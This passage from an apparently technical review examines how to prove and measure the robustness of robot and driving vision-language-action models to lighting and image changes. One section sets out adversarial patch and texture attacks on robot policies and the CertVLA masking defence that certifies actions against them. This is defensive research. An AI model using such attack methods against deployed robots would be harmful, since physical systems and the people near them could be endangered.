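The objection that a full VLA is too large applies to bound propagation, but not to trying every possible image, which requires no analysis of the weights. Szász and colleagues show that rounding can invalidate a proof, but this is much less likely in an ordinary network when the proof leaves a large margin, so the objection about rounding is too strong.

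The objection about the world model becomes serious when someone uses a narrow proof to support a broad claim. For example, a proof about brightness shifts doesn't justify advertising a robot as "proven robust to lighting" without separate evidence about real lamps. Simulated tests have the same weakness, because a million successful episodes under simulated lamps don't establish that real lamps affect the robot in the same way. Tests under real lamps avoid this problem, but they are slow, so they can cover only a few lighting conditions.

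## From a bound on perception to a guarantee on the robot's actions

Most of the proofs described so far cover a single query. Whether a small error at every query adds up to a missed grasp depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond when something is slightly out of place.

### How small errors grow over an episode

Suppose a robot runs the same task twice, once in normal light and once under a dim lamp. Let e(t) be the distance between the gripper's positions in the two runs after t steps. At the next step, the dim image can change the action, which moves the gripper by at most d. The existing distance can also grow or shrink, because a gripper in a different place gets different images and would move differently even in normal light. If one step multiplies that distance by at most L, then

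e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + d

Both runs start from the same position, so e(0) = 0. This gives e(1) ≤ d, then e(2) ≤ L·d + d, then e(3) ≤ L²·d + L·d + d. After T steps the terms add up to

e(T) ≤ d·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

if L is not 1, and to T·d if it is. The table gives the bound after 220 steps, or 11 seconds at 20 actions per second. The last column gives the d that would keep the gripper within 10 millimetres, the room to spare around the 6-centimetre mug in the earlier example.

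| L | Bound with d = 1 mm | d needed to stay within 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 49 mm | 0.20 mm |
| 1 | 220 mm | 0.045 mm |
| 1.02 | 3.85 m | 0.0026 mm |

With L = 0.98, each step removes at least 2 per cent of the existing displacement, and the bound stays within 50 millimetres however long the episode lasts. With L = 1.02, the bound is longer than most robot arms and therefore useless. Whether a given limit on the action at each step is useful thus depends on the task.

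The formula gives an upper limit, and real errors may partly cancel. If L were 1 and each 1-millimetre error had a random direction, the typical total after 220 steps would be about 15 millimetres, well below the limit of 220. But a lamp that stays dim for the whole episode may cause gripper errors in the same direction at every step, so a tester can't assume they will cancel.

The limit d must also hold in every state the robot can reach, including states it reaches only because of the dim lamp. A proof for images recorded in normal light does not establish that the limit holds once the arm has drifted.

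Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the difference between a policy learned this way and its teacher can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule this out. The paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent the growth. These results concern errors from imperfect learning, but an error caused by lighting enters the same closed loop.

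### What contact and grasping do to L

L is about 1 while the arm moves through free space between queries, because a gripper that is 5 millimetres too far left stays 5 millimetres too far left. When the policy receives a new image, L falls if the policy steers back towards the mug and rises if it overcorrects.

Contact can reduce position errors. When two fingers close on a mug, they push it towards the middle of the gripper, so the mug can end up in almost the same place between the fingers even if its starting position varies by several millimetres.

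Contact can also greatly enlarge an error. A gripper that is 9.5 millimetres off slides over the mug, while one that is 10.5 millimetres off lands on the rim and may knock the mug over. If this 1-millimetre difference grows to 50 millimetres, L is 50 for that step. Two gripper positions closer together, on either side of the boundary between sliding over the mug and hitting the rim, would give a larger value, so no finite L holds across that boundary.

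A tester doesn't need an L for the collision if they can prove that the collision can't happen, and the task determines how small d must be for that proof. Suppose the approach takes 100 steps with L = 0.98, and the gripper is perfectly centred in normal light. With d = 1 millimetre, the bound at the end of the approach is 43 millimetres, which doesn't rule out hitting the rim. With d = 0.2 millimetres, the bound is 8.7 millimetres, so the fingers provably clear the mug.

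### Deriving the permitted error from the task

We can also reason in the other direction, starting from the error the task tolerates and working back to the error the perception network may make. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) does this for a network that locates 23 keypoints, which are fixed places on the surface of a parked aeroplane. A separate program uses these keypoints to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

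Luo and Liu start with the error they permit in the final result. In the loosest version, this is 10 degrees of rotation around each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres of displacement along the three axes. They then use a linear approximation to convert these limits into a set of inequalities that the keypoint errors must satisfy together.

Joint limits are useful because errors in different keypoints can cancel out. Suppose a robot calculates a mug's centre as the midpoint between two points on its rim and needs the centre to within 2 pixels. If one point is 5 pixels too far left and the other 5 pixels too far right, the midpoint is still exact. Separate limits would have to restrict each point's error to 2 pixels, so they would reject this harmless case.

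To check the joint limits, the verifier first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could output. A heatmap gives each pixel a score, and the network places the keypoint at the pixel with the highest score. An integer program then searches the set for heatmaps whose keypoints violate the inequalities. If it finds none, the specification holds. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

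The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64-by-64-pixel colour images. The table gives results for brightness shifts of up to two levels in an 8-bit image. The tolerance is a fraction of the loosest version. Each percentage is out of only the images that meet the tolerance without any brightness change. In the sampled test, an image passes if 100 random images from the range all meet the specification.

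| Tolerance | Images | Proved, joint limits | Proved, separate limits | Passed sampled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 99.0% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 63.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 7.2% | 0% | 88.6% |

The separate limits come from *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. With them, every proof fails at half the tolerance, although the network passes every sampled test there. Joint limits therefore recover many proofs that had failed only because the specification was stricter than the task required. At a tenth of the tolerance, the network meets the specification on fewer than half of the 200 unaltered images, and Luo and Liu prove robustness for only seven.

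The proof is sound for the keypoints, but the step from keypoints to position relies on the linear approximation. A tester would also have to bound the error of that approximation to complete the argument. The proof also covers only changes of up to two levels, and dimming a lamp can easily change an image by far more.

A VLA has no keypoints between the camera and the action, so the method suits robots with a separate perception network. A tester could still limit combinations of a VLA's action numbers instead of each number separately, because the gripper may end up in the right place if the elbow cancels an error in the shoulder joint.

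### Following every state the system could enter

Reachability analysis calculates, at each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. It can replace the single number L with a calculation for the particular robot, controller and scene. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, such as a fallen pole, the property holds for every starting state in the initial range.

The difficulty with a camera is that the verifier needs a formula for the image at each possible state. The pipeline in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* cuts the scene into parts and moves each part separately. One test system is Acrobot, two linked arms that swing in a plane. If the upper arm's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the lower arm's between 10 and 13, the verifier proceeds as follows:

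1. It converts these ranges into a rotation for the upper arm's picture, and a rotation plus a shift for the lower arm's.
2. It calculates linear limits for every pixel of each part, and for the part's mask, which determines where the part covers the background.
3. It combines the parts into limits on the complete image.
4. It propagates these limits through the controller to obtain a range of actions.
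5. It applies the range of actions to the equations of motion and encloses all the possible next states in a box, which becomes the starting range for the next step.

In the third step, each pixel becomes α times the part's colour plus (1 − α) times the colour behind it, where α is the mask's value. The verifier has to multiply two uncertain numbers, as in an attention layer, and it again bounds the product above and below with linear functions.

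The tests used a pendulum, Acrobot, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, about a fifth as many pixels as OpenVLA's input. At this size, calculating the image limits for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The resulting boxes stayed useful for several steps, then became looser. They grew fastest for Acrobot's lower arm, whose position depends on both joint angles.

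The boxes can grow even when the robot corrects its errors, because a verifier that treats the displacement and the correction as unrelated must allow for the case where they add up. Limits widen in flow matching for the same reason.

Boxes were also somewhat looser for the largest images, but each image size had its own controller, so the cause could be the controller's behaviour rather than the number of pixels. The experiments varied the starting state but not the lighting or camera position. The underlying formula includes brightness and contrast, so a tester could vary those too.

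Manipulation would need more than this pipeline, which assumes known equations of motion and parts that move like flat cut-outs. A robot arm turns in depth and can block the camera's view of its own gripper. During a grasp, if the box of possible states contains both a centred gripper and one above the rim, the next box will contain both a lifted mug and a fallen one.

### Learned cameras and the height of the sun

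A small network that generates the camera image from the system's state can replace the hand-built formula. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train such a network to reproduce the camera's images and to make the controller output the same action for the generated image as for the real one.

In MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to climb a hill, this additional training objective cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The gap between the real and the modelled path fell from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the state range, although the pictures became slightly less accurate. In CartPole, the same change cut the action error by almost two thirds, but the path gap did not shrink. The two systems respond differently to action errors, so a tester can't infer the path error from the action error alone.

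Geng and colleagues computed reachable sets over 20 steps for four systems and found that the vision part caused most of the looseness in those sets. Their method splits the starting range where a split most reduces the uncertainty in the actions. For CartPole, it left 8.18 per cent of the starting range undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88 per cent when every dimension was split.

The closest published result to a closed-loop proof about lighting is for a car rather than a robot arm. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies an automatic brake that has to stop the car before an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, and another chooses the braking force from that estimate and the car's speed. A third network, with only 28,591 parameters, generates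 the image from the car's state and the sun's altitude, which can be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees. The verifier lets the altitude change freely at every step, so a proof covers a fixed sun as well as less realistic cases in which the altitude jumps between steps.

The test divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 10,000 cells, and follows the car for 238 steps. After 550 hours on a graphics card, the verifier had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed. Most of the crashes are unavoidable, because even full braking, at 7.93 metres per second squared, can't prevent a collision in about 32 per cent of the grid.

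Basic forward reachability proved only 305 cells safe. For 4,216 others, the verifier also worked backwards from a crash. It calculated which states could still lead to one and showed that the car could not be in any of them at an intermediate step. This reduces the number of steps over which the limits have to stay tight.

The proof applies to the learned camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally connects that model to the real camera. On new simulated images, the model's typical pixel error was 12 per cent of the full brightness range, or about 30 levels in an 8-bit image, far more than the two levels that Luo and Liu allow. Some of this error may not affect the braking, but the proof doesn't establish how much.

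The colour-image result also depends on using a distance estimator without attention. In a separate comparison, the verifier used about 10 hours of computing per estimator on the same part of the grid. It proved 120 cells with a convolutional estimator, 55 with an attention-based one of similar size, and 10 with a larger attention-based one that was more than twice as accurate.

Another obstacle for robot arms is the number of state variables. The car has two. An arm with seven joints and a mug with three coordinates and three angles have 13 in total, not counting speeds. Dividing the range of each variable into 100 parts would produce 10²⁶ cells.

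### Certified action chunks under a local patch

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies actions from full-sized VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5, without propagating bounds through the network or modelling the scene. It can do this because its threat model is much narrower. An attacker can change only one small square of each camera image, for example with a printed sticker, but can put anything in that square and move it between queries.

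The threat is a square patch covering a small part of the image. A small highlight that fits inside the patch would count, but dimming the room or moving the camera would not, because either one changes pixels across the whole image. One of the tested patch sizes is 38 by 38 pixels, which covers 2.9 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

#### Covering masks

The defence doesn't know where the patch is, so it uses a fixed set of square masks that blank out different parts of the image. If the masks have side M and lie s pixels apart, every patch of side P fits completely inside at least one of them as long as

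P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks of 75 pixels spaced 38 pixels apart can cover any 38-pixel patch. A 224-pixel image needs five positions in each direction, or 25 masks.

At each query, the program blanks out one region with a mask and records the resulting action chunk. It then adds each of the 25 masks in turn as a second mask and compares the new chunks with the recorded one. If they all match the recorded chunk within a tolerance, the robot executes it. Otherwise, the program tries another first mask.

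The argument depends on agreement under every choice of second mask. One of those masks must cover the patch, and with the patch hidden, the doubly masked image is the same as it would be without an attack. The executed chunk is therefore within tolerance of a chunk that the patch can't have influenced. This holds for any patch content, including a patch designed by someone who knows the defence. For a model such as π0, the argument also requires a fixed random start.

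With 25 masks, the method runs the model at least 27 times per query, including once on the unmasked image, and up to 651 times if no first mask passes. At OpenVLA's six runs per second, each query takes between 4.5 seconds and nearly two minutes if the runs are sequential.

#### The calibrated tolerance

Two useful action chunks are rarely identical, so Lu and colleagues measure how much masking changes the actions when there is no patch. They scale each number in a chunk to its permitted range, then average the differences between two chunks. For every pair of masks, they record the 95th percentile of this average over ordinary episodes and divide later differences by it. They do this because a mask over the gripper may normally change the action much more than one over an empty corner.

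They then need one threshold for all the scaled differences. Suppose that at one query, the largest scaled difference over all second masks is 1.8 for one first mask, 0.9 for another and 1.4 for a third. The query's score is the lowest of these, 0.9, because only one first mask has to be acceptable. The episode's score is the highest score among its queries, because every query has to pass. They calculate this score for each episode in a new set of unattacked episodes and choose a threshold that a future unattacked episode's score should not exceed, with a given probability.

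They set that probability at no less than 50 per cent, which puts the threshold near the median score. With a large calibration set, about half of ordinary episodes should pass, yet OpenVLA-OFT completes and certifies an average of 94 per cent of episodes under patch attack. The calibration set may have been small, or its episodes may have differed from the defended ones, which would invalidate the guaranteed rate. The argument about hidden patches is unaffected because it holds for any threshold.

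The tolerance reflects how much the policy normally varies under masks, whereas Luo and Liu derive theirs from what the task allows. A policy that becomes erratic when a mask covers the mug therefore gets a large tolerance in that situation. The measure is also an average over eight actions of seven numbers each, so one completely reversed gripper command adds only 1/56, or about 0.018.

#### The flag and the results

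Each query produces a flag that is true if the chunk passed. The episode's flag is true only if every query passed. If a query fails, the robot continues with the best chunk the program found, but the episode loses its certificate.

Long episodes are therefore harder to certify. If each query independently had a 97 per cent chance of passing, an episode with 14 queries would pass 65 per cent of the time.

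The table gives averages over the four LIBERO groups, in per cent. "Defended" is the success rate under attack when the defence is used, and "certified" counts only successes in which every query passed. In the texture attack, the attacker changes the surface of an object instead of adding a patch. The OpenVLA model was trained further on images with two masks.

| Model | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
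|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Results differ widely between task groups, which the averages do not show. On the Spatial tasks, π0 succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes under patch attack but received a certificate in only 36 per cent. On the Long tasks under texture attack, OpenVLA succeeded in 37 per cent of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 40 per cent.

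A robot could stop at the first failed query so that it never executes an uncertified action. For π0 under patch attack, about 22 of every 100 episodes would then be interrupted instead of succeeding.

On a physical arm, π0.5 picked and placed an object in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. With the defence, it succeeded in six of ten trials with the patch, and three of those successes were certified. Two additional successes in ten trials could easily be chance, so the simulated results are much stronger evidence that the defence works.

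### From consistent actions to a completed task

The certificate in Lu and colleagues' work limits how far each executed chunk can be from a patch-free one at the state the robot has actually reached. It gives the same kind of bound as d for every query in the episode but doesn't include L, so the robot could pass every check and still drift away from the mug.

To close this gap, they add an assumption called dual-mask rollout correctness. Under this assumption, every defended episode succeeds if each executed chunk is within tolerance of a chunk that the policy would output at the same query with some pair of masks and no patch. A true episode flag then guarantees that the robot completes its task, whatever patch the attacker uses.

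Most of the difficulty of proving task success is now in checking that the assumption holds. Lu and colleagues adapted it from PatchCleanser, an earlier defence for image classifiers. For a classifier, the tester can easily check the equivalent condition on a given clean image by running the classifier with every pair of masks and seeing whether the label is right each time. But a robot's later images depend on its earlier actions, so the tester would have to try every sequence of mask pairs. With 25 masks and 14 queries there are about 10³⁹ sequences, and each allows a continuous range of actions.

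Lu and colleagues tested whether VLAs still behave sensibly under random single and double masks. Their test makes the assumption more plausible, but it samples only a few of the permitted sequences. It also covers only the masked actions, not the nearby actions that the tolerance allows.

Refuting the assumption is much easier, because one certified episode that ends in failure is a counterexample. The published success rates don't show whether any such episodes occurred, since the certified column counts only successes. OpenVLA-OFT failed in an average of 6 per cent of episodes under patch attack, and any of those failures with a true flag would disprove the assumption for its task. Reporting the flags of failed episodes would therefore test the assumption with little extra work.

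Even if hundreds of certified episodes all succeeded, the resulting limit on the failure rate would apply only to patches drawn the same way as in the test. An attacker can choose a patch that random sampling is unlikely to produce, and the guarantee of task success is supposed to hold for that patch too.

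## Measured links between perception errors and action errors

A test of a robot's perception is most useful if perception errors predict action errors. To find out whether they do, researchers must record an intermediate output and the resulting action for the same image. The most detailed studies of this kind use driving models, because some of these models write a short explanation of each manoeuvre as well as planning a path.

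### Changed explanations and changed paths

Alpamayo R1, an open driving VLA from Nvidia with 10 billion parameters, takes images from several cameras and the car's recent movement, writes an explanation such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead", and plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes with the original images and then with noise, fog or a change in brightness. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 34 per cent of the 15,968 comparisons. The planned path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres when it changed.

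Both distances are measured from the path the model planned on the original images, not from the path the car took. The published formula squares the shifts of all 64 points, adds them up and takes the square root. If every point moves by 1 metre, the result is 8 metres, so 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat anything above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but a shift of only about 0.6 metres per point can produce a 5-metre result.

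In the table, "added error" is the increase in the average distance from the path the car actually took. That average was 2.00 metres on the original images. "Flagged" is the share of shifts above 5 metres that came with a changed explanation.

| Condition | Explanation changed | Shift above 5 m | Flagged | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 0.01 m |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 0.07 m |
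| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 0.15 m |
| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 0.30 m |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 0.05 m |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 0.06 m |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 0.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 0.09 m |

Darkness changed 39 per cent of the explanations and moved half of the paths by more than 5 metres, but it added only 0.05 metres of error, which could be due to chance. Two paths can be far apart and equally wrong. For example, if the original path ends 2 metres to the left of the real one and the new path ends 2 metres to the right, the endpoint has moved 4 metres but the error is the same.

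A changed explanation is usually a correct alarm, since 83 per cent of the changes came with a shift above 5 metres. An unchanged explanation is much less reassuring, because under the heaviest noise 55 per cent of the scenes with an unchanged explanation still had a shift above 5 metres. The alarm also needs a clear image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that instead compare an explanation from the newer Alpamayo 1.5 with the path from the same query.

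### How much the text changes

An alarm might work better if it measured how much of the explanation had changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this in *When and How Severely*, a June follow-up, using the 5,443 comparisons in which the explanation changed. The share of words that the two explanations had in common was almost uncorrelated with the shift in the path (−0.027). The average shift was the same for explanations with almost no words in common as for those that shared between 10 and 90 per cent of their words.

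This follow-up result covers only comparisons in which the explanation changed. Over all 15,968 comparisons, Priyadershi and Frtunikj had found a correlation of −0.54 between the path shift and a similarity score designed to capture meaning. Recording only whether the explanation changed gave a correlation of 0.53. The similarity score's correlation therefore probably reflects mostly the difference between changed and unchanged explanations, which the follow-up excluded.

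Word overlap is also a poor measure of meaning. "Turn left at the junction" and "turn right at the junction" share 67 per cent of their words, while "turn left at the junction" and "go left at the crossing" share only 43 per cent. The follow-up did not test a meaning-based score on the changed explanations alone.

The two papers also describe the changes differently. According to *Lost in Fog*, 98.9 per cent of changed explanations have a different action word or refer to a different object, and paraphrases are negligible. In the follow-up, 71 per cent of the changes keep the category of action, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj call these surface rewrites. Both numbers can be right if many explanations keep the action but name a different object, although such a change is not a paraphrase.

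### Levels of severity

In the follow-up, Priyadershi and Frtunikj also examined how far the path moves once the explanation has changed. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to the shifts, and six curves fitted best. The lowest curve has a mean of 5.3 metres and accounts for 35 per cent of the shifts. The others have means of 16.0, 29.4, 47.2, 76.0 and 124.2 metres, and the two highest together account for about 5 per cent.

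They interpret this as evidence that failures come in discrete levels. The evidence is weak, because it also takes several bell curves to fit a smooth distribution with one peak and a long tail well. From the third band upwards, each band's average is 1.6 to 1.8 times the one below, but a smooth tail could easily produce such regular spacing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj present the bands as a summary of these data and make no claim about decisions inside the model.

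The bands are still useful for reporting rare, large shifts that do not show up in an average. When the explanation changed, heavy noise and brightening moved the path by similar average amounts (23.3 and 21.0 metres), but the two highest bands contained 7.5 per cent of the shifts under noise and 4.9 per cent under brightening. The share in those bands differed more by type of scene, at 11.8 per cent for stop signals and 2.9 per cent for lane keeping, probably because a wrong choice between stopping and driving on displaces most of the path.

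They also give each type of scene a noise limit, which is the highest tested level at which the average error stays within 15 per cent of normal. The limit is 70 for stop signals and 50 for lane keeping, so the scenes with the more severe failures have the higher limit. But these limits are uncertain. The limit for all classified scenes together is 50 because the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, just 5 millimetres above the maximum allowed. When they resampled the stop-signal scenes, the limit was 70 in only 56 per cent of the resamples.

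### Why the link doesn't show that reasoning causes the action

Suppose fog hides the car ahead, and the model writes that the road is clear and plans to speed up. The explanation may have caused the new plan, but the fog may also have changed the explanation and the plan separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and call the link correlational. Training makes such a link likely. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the developers built the training data so that each explanation closely matches the car's path. A model can learn to produce matching pairs without using the explanation to compute the path.

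Random sampling could also account for part of the link. The model picks each word at random from several likely candidates. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random number generator before every run, so identical images give identical results. But a slightly altered image changes the candidates' probabilities, and the same random number can then produce a different word. If the path depends on random numbers drawn after the explanation, a longer or shorter explanation also changes which numbers the path uses. Rerunning the original images with new random numbers would show how far the path moves when the explanation changes without any noise or fog.

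They also report a correlation of 0.99 across the eight conditions between the share of changed explanations and the average shift. This is much less impressive than it looks. If a changed explanation comes with a shift of about 22 metres in every condition, and an unchanged one with a much smaller shift, conditions with more changed explanations will automatically have larger average shifts.

One of their experiments does intervene on the explanation, by limiting the model's text to a single token so that it can't explain anything. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, about the same effect as the heaviest noise. The model therefore plans better when it writes an explanation first, but the experiment doesn't establish that the meaning of the explanation matters. The benefit may come from the extra computation, or the one-token runs may do worse because they are too unlike anything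 in training.

A researcher can test whether the meaning of a model's explanation affects its path by editing the explanation and checking whether the path changes to match. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses this method and also removes important objects from the camera images. It describes earlier work in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without explanations. They found that planning could remain strong without explanations and concluded that the explanation is a by-product. However, comparing separately trained models can't establish whether any one of them uses its own explanation.

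Tests that hide objects raise doubts about how driving VLMs reason. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), hiding an irrelevant object changed the models' decisions about as much as hiding the relevant one. People changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden.

### Noise in images and noise in actions

The driving studies disturb only the images, while *RobustVLA* (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) also disturbs the robot's actions. Of its 17 perturbations, six affect the camera image, including blur, rotation and colour changes; three affect the environment, including the lighting; three reword the instruction; and five alter the actions after the model has output them.

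Actions were the most fragile of the four. On LIBERO, π0's success rate fell to 52.4 per cent when the testers added noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range to its actions, and to zero at 5 per cent. Noise in the model's inputs seriously reduced performance only at much higher levels.

These disturbances are less comparable than their percentages suggest. A network that combines thousands of pixels can average out much of the random noise in them. Action noise is added after the network's output, so nothing can filter it before the arm moves. It adds directly to the error that can grow over an episode, and the next images may show the arm in positions the demonstrations did not cover. The result therefore measures how much action error the robot tolerates, not how much action error a change in the image produces.

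It can still help a tester choose a tolerance for an action property. Random errors of 5 per cent of the action range make every π0 episode fail, so a proof that dim light changes each action by at most that much would give little assurance that the robot will succeed.

The paper also tested BYOVLA, a method that finds image regions that affect the policy but are irrelevant to the task and paints over them. With π0, it raised the success rate by 22.3 points for images with dead pixels and by 7.3 points for Gaussian noise, but by only 4.0 points on average over all the visual perturbations. It did not help with the non-visual perturbations, which is unsurprising because editing an image can't correct a motor that overshoots or clarify an ambiguous instruction.

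A small drop in success can mean that the model barely uses the altered input, rather than that it is robust. Fei and colleagues found that VLAs make little use of the instruction in LIBERO, so rewording it may be harmless because the model doesn't use it. For a similar reason, coloured light barely affected the SmolVLA model that performed just as well on greyscale images.

### What a perception score leaves unknown

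Another way to measure perception is to ask a VLM about the scene. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has about 7,200 test items with difficult materials, viewpoints, lighting or object arrangements. Some are multiple-choice questions, and others require the VLM to mark an object or a free space in the picture. The best of the 16 VLMs tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1 per cent.

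Some items pair the same question with an ordinary picture and with a version edited to make it harder. The table gives each model family's accuracy in per cent.

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

InternVL3.5 had the smallest drop in accuracy, but only because it gave so few right answers to begin with. Ranking the model families by the size of the drop would therefore put the least accurate one first.

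A model's performance depends as much on the type of answer required as on the difficulty of the picture. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 92.9 per cent of the planning questions correctly but scored only 42.5 per cent at locating a target object. Grasping depends more on the object's location, so a high overall score can hide the weakness that affects it most.

Even the location score is a poor guide to whether a grasp will succeed. When a VLM marks a point, anywhere on the object counts as correct. On the 6-centimetre mug from the earlier example, a point at the edge is 3 centimetres from the centre, so a gripper with 1 centimetre to spare would miss if it aimed there. When the VLM draws a box, the main score requires a 95 per cent overlap with the correct box. A box of the mug's width placed 2 millimetres too far to one side would fail this test, although the gripper would succeed.

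Wu and colleagues don't run any robot actions, so their benchmark doesn't show how many of these errors would affect a movement. Further training on robot data may change the VLM's errors, a model such as SmolVLA uses the VLM's internal features instead of its answers, and new images may let the robot correct an early mistake. A tester would have to run a VLA built on the same VLM in the same scenes to connect the benchmark score to control.

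### A bound on capability plus robustness

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, looks for a theoretical limit that applies to every VLA. The limit uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let X be the original image and X̃ the image after an attacker adds a change δ. The model's actions for these images are A and Ã, and the demonstrator's action is A*. Tai defines

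capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

and proves that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

where H(A*) is the total uncertainty about the demonstrator's action. The proof has three short steps. Knowing A can't remove more uncertainty about A* than there is, so capability is at most H(A*). The model computes A from X and Ã from X̃, and computation can't create shared information, so I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃). Finally, I(A; δ) is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise the total.

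For OpenVLA on LIBERO, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, Tai measured a capability of about 6.5 nats and a robustness of about 1.3 nats. The bound on their sum is about 3,900 nats. Tai says the bound is loose by about a thousand nats and describes it as a ceiling, not a prediction of what a model can achieve. Using the image encoder's features lowers the bound to between 86 and 142 nats.

A simpler argument gives a lower limit than either. An OpenVLA action has seven numbers with 256 bins each, so it can carry at most 7 × ln 256 = 38.8 nats, and robustness can't exceed that. Since H(A*) is about 26 nats, the sum is at most about 65 nats, whatever the attacker does to the image.

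The theorem doesn't establish Tai's conclusion that developers must trade capability against robustness. It limits each separately, and in one of Tai's examples, a model that copies its input reaches both maximums at once. A developer with thousands of nats to spare could also improve both. Tai reports no violations in 308 tests, but in the OpenVLA tests the limit was so high that no measurement could have violated it.

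The robustness score also doesn't measure whether the actions stay correct. If an attack reversed every movement, A would still determine Ã exactly, and the score could be high. In Tai's tests on the Spatial tasks, the score rose from 1.26 to 1.46 nats as the attack grew from 2/255 to 16/255. The success rate fell from 83 per cent to zero over the same range, though each level had only six episodes.

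Tai also proposes the slack, the gap between the limit and the measured sum, as a diagnostic. A larger slack came with a lower success rate across eight conditions, half of them without an attack (a correlation of −0.84), but with a higher success rate across the four attack strengths (0.96). The negative correlation appears to come from how the slack was calculated. The published slack for the Spatial tasks without an attack is 17.9 nats, which equals 26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 and so leaves out I(X; X̃). That term should be largest without an attack, because the two images are then identical. Including it would give the conditions without an attack the largest slack instead of the smallest.

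### Which measures predict a failed action

Of the measures that don't use the action itself, a changed explanation has the best evidence, though it comes from one driving model and concerns changes of plan, not collisions or failed tasks. Word overlap doesn't improve the prediction once the explanation has changed, and Tai's robustness score moved in the wrong direction. VLM accuracy may be a good predictor, but *RoboStressBench* doesn't test it as one.

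A measure based on the model's actions looks more promising. *RobustVLA* reports a correlation of −0.95 between π0's success rate and its flow-matching loss, which measures how badly the model reproduces demonstrated actions. This was a pilot study with a reported p-value below 0.05, which a correlation that strong can reach with only five data points. Calculating the loss requires a demonstrated action for every image, so a tester can use it before deployment, but a robot can't use it to detect errors during operation.

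A tester could compare the candidate measures directly by running a VLA from the same starting positions under several hundred lighting conditions and camera positions. For each run, they would record the shift in the image features, the error in the mug's estimated location, the change in the first action chunk, and whether the task succeeded. They should also compare the measures at a fixed brightness, because two measures that both get worse in dim light will correlate even if neither affects the other.
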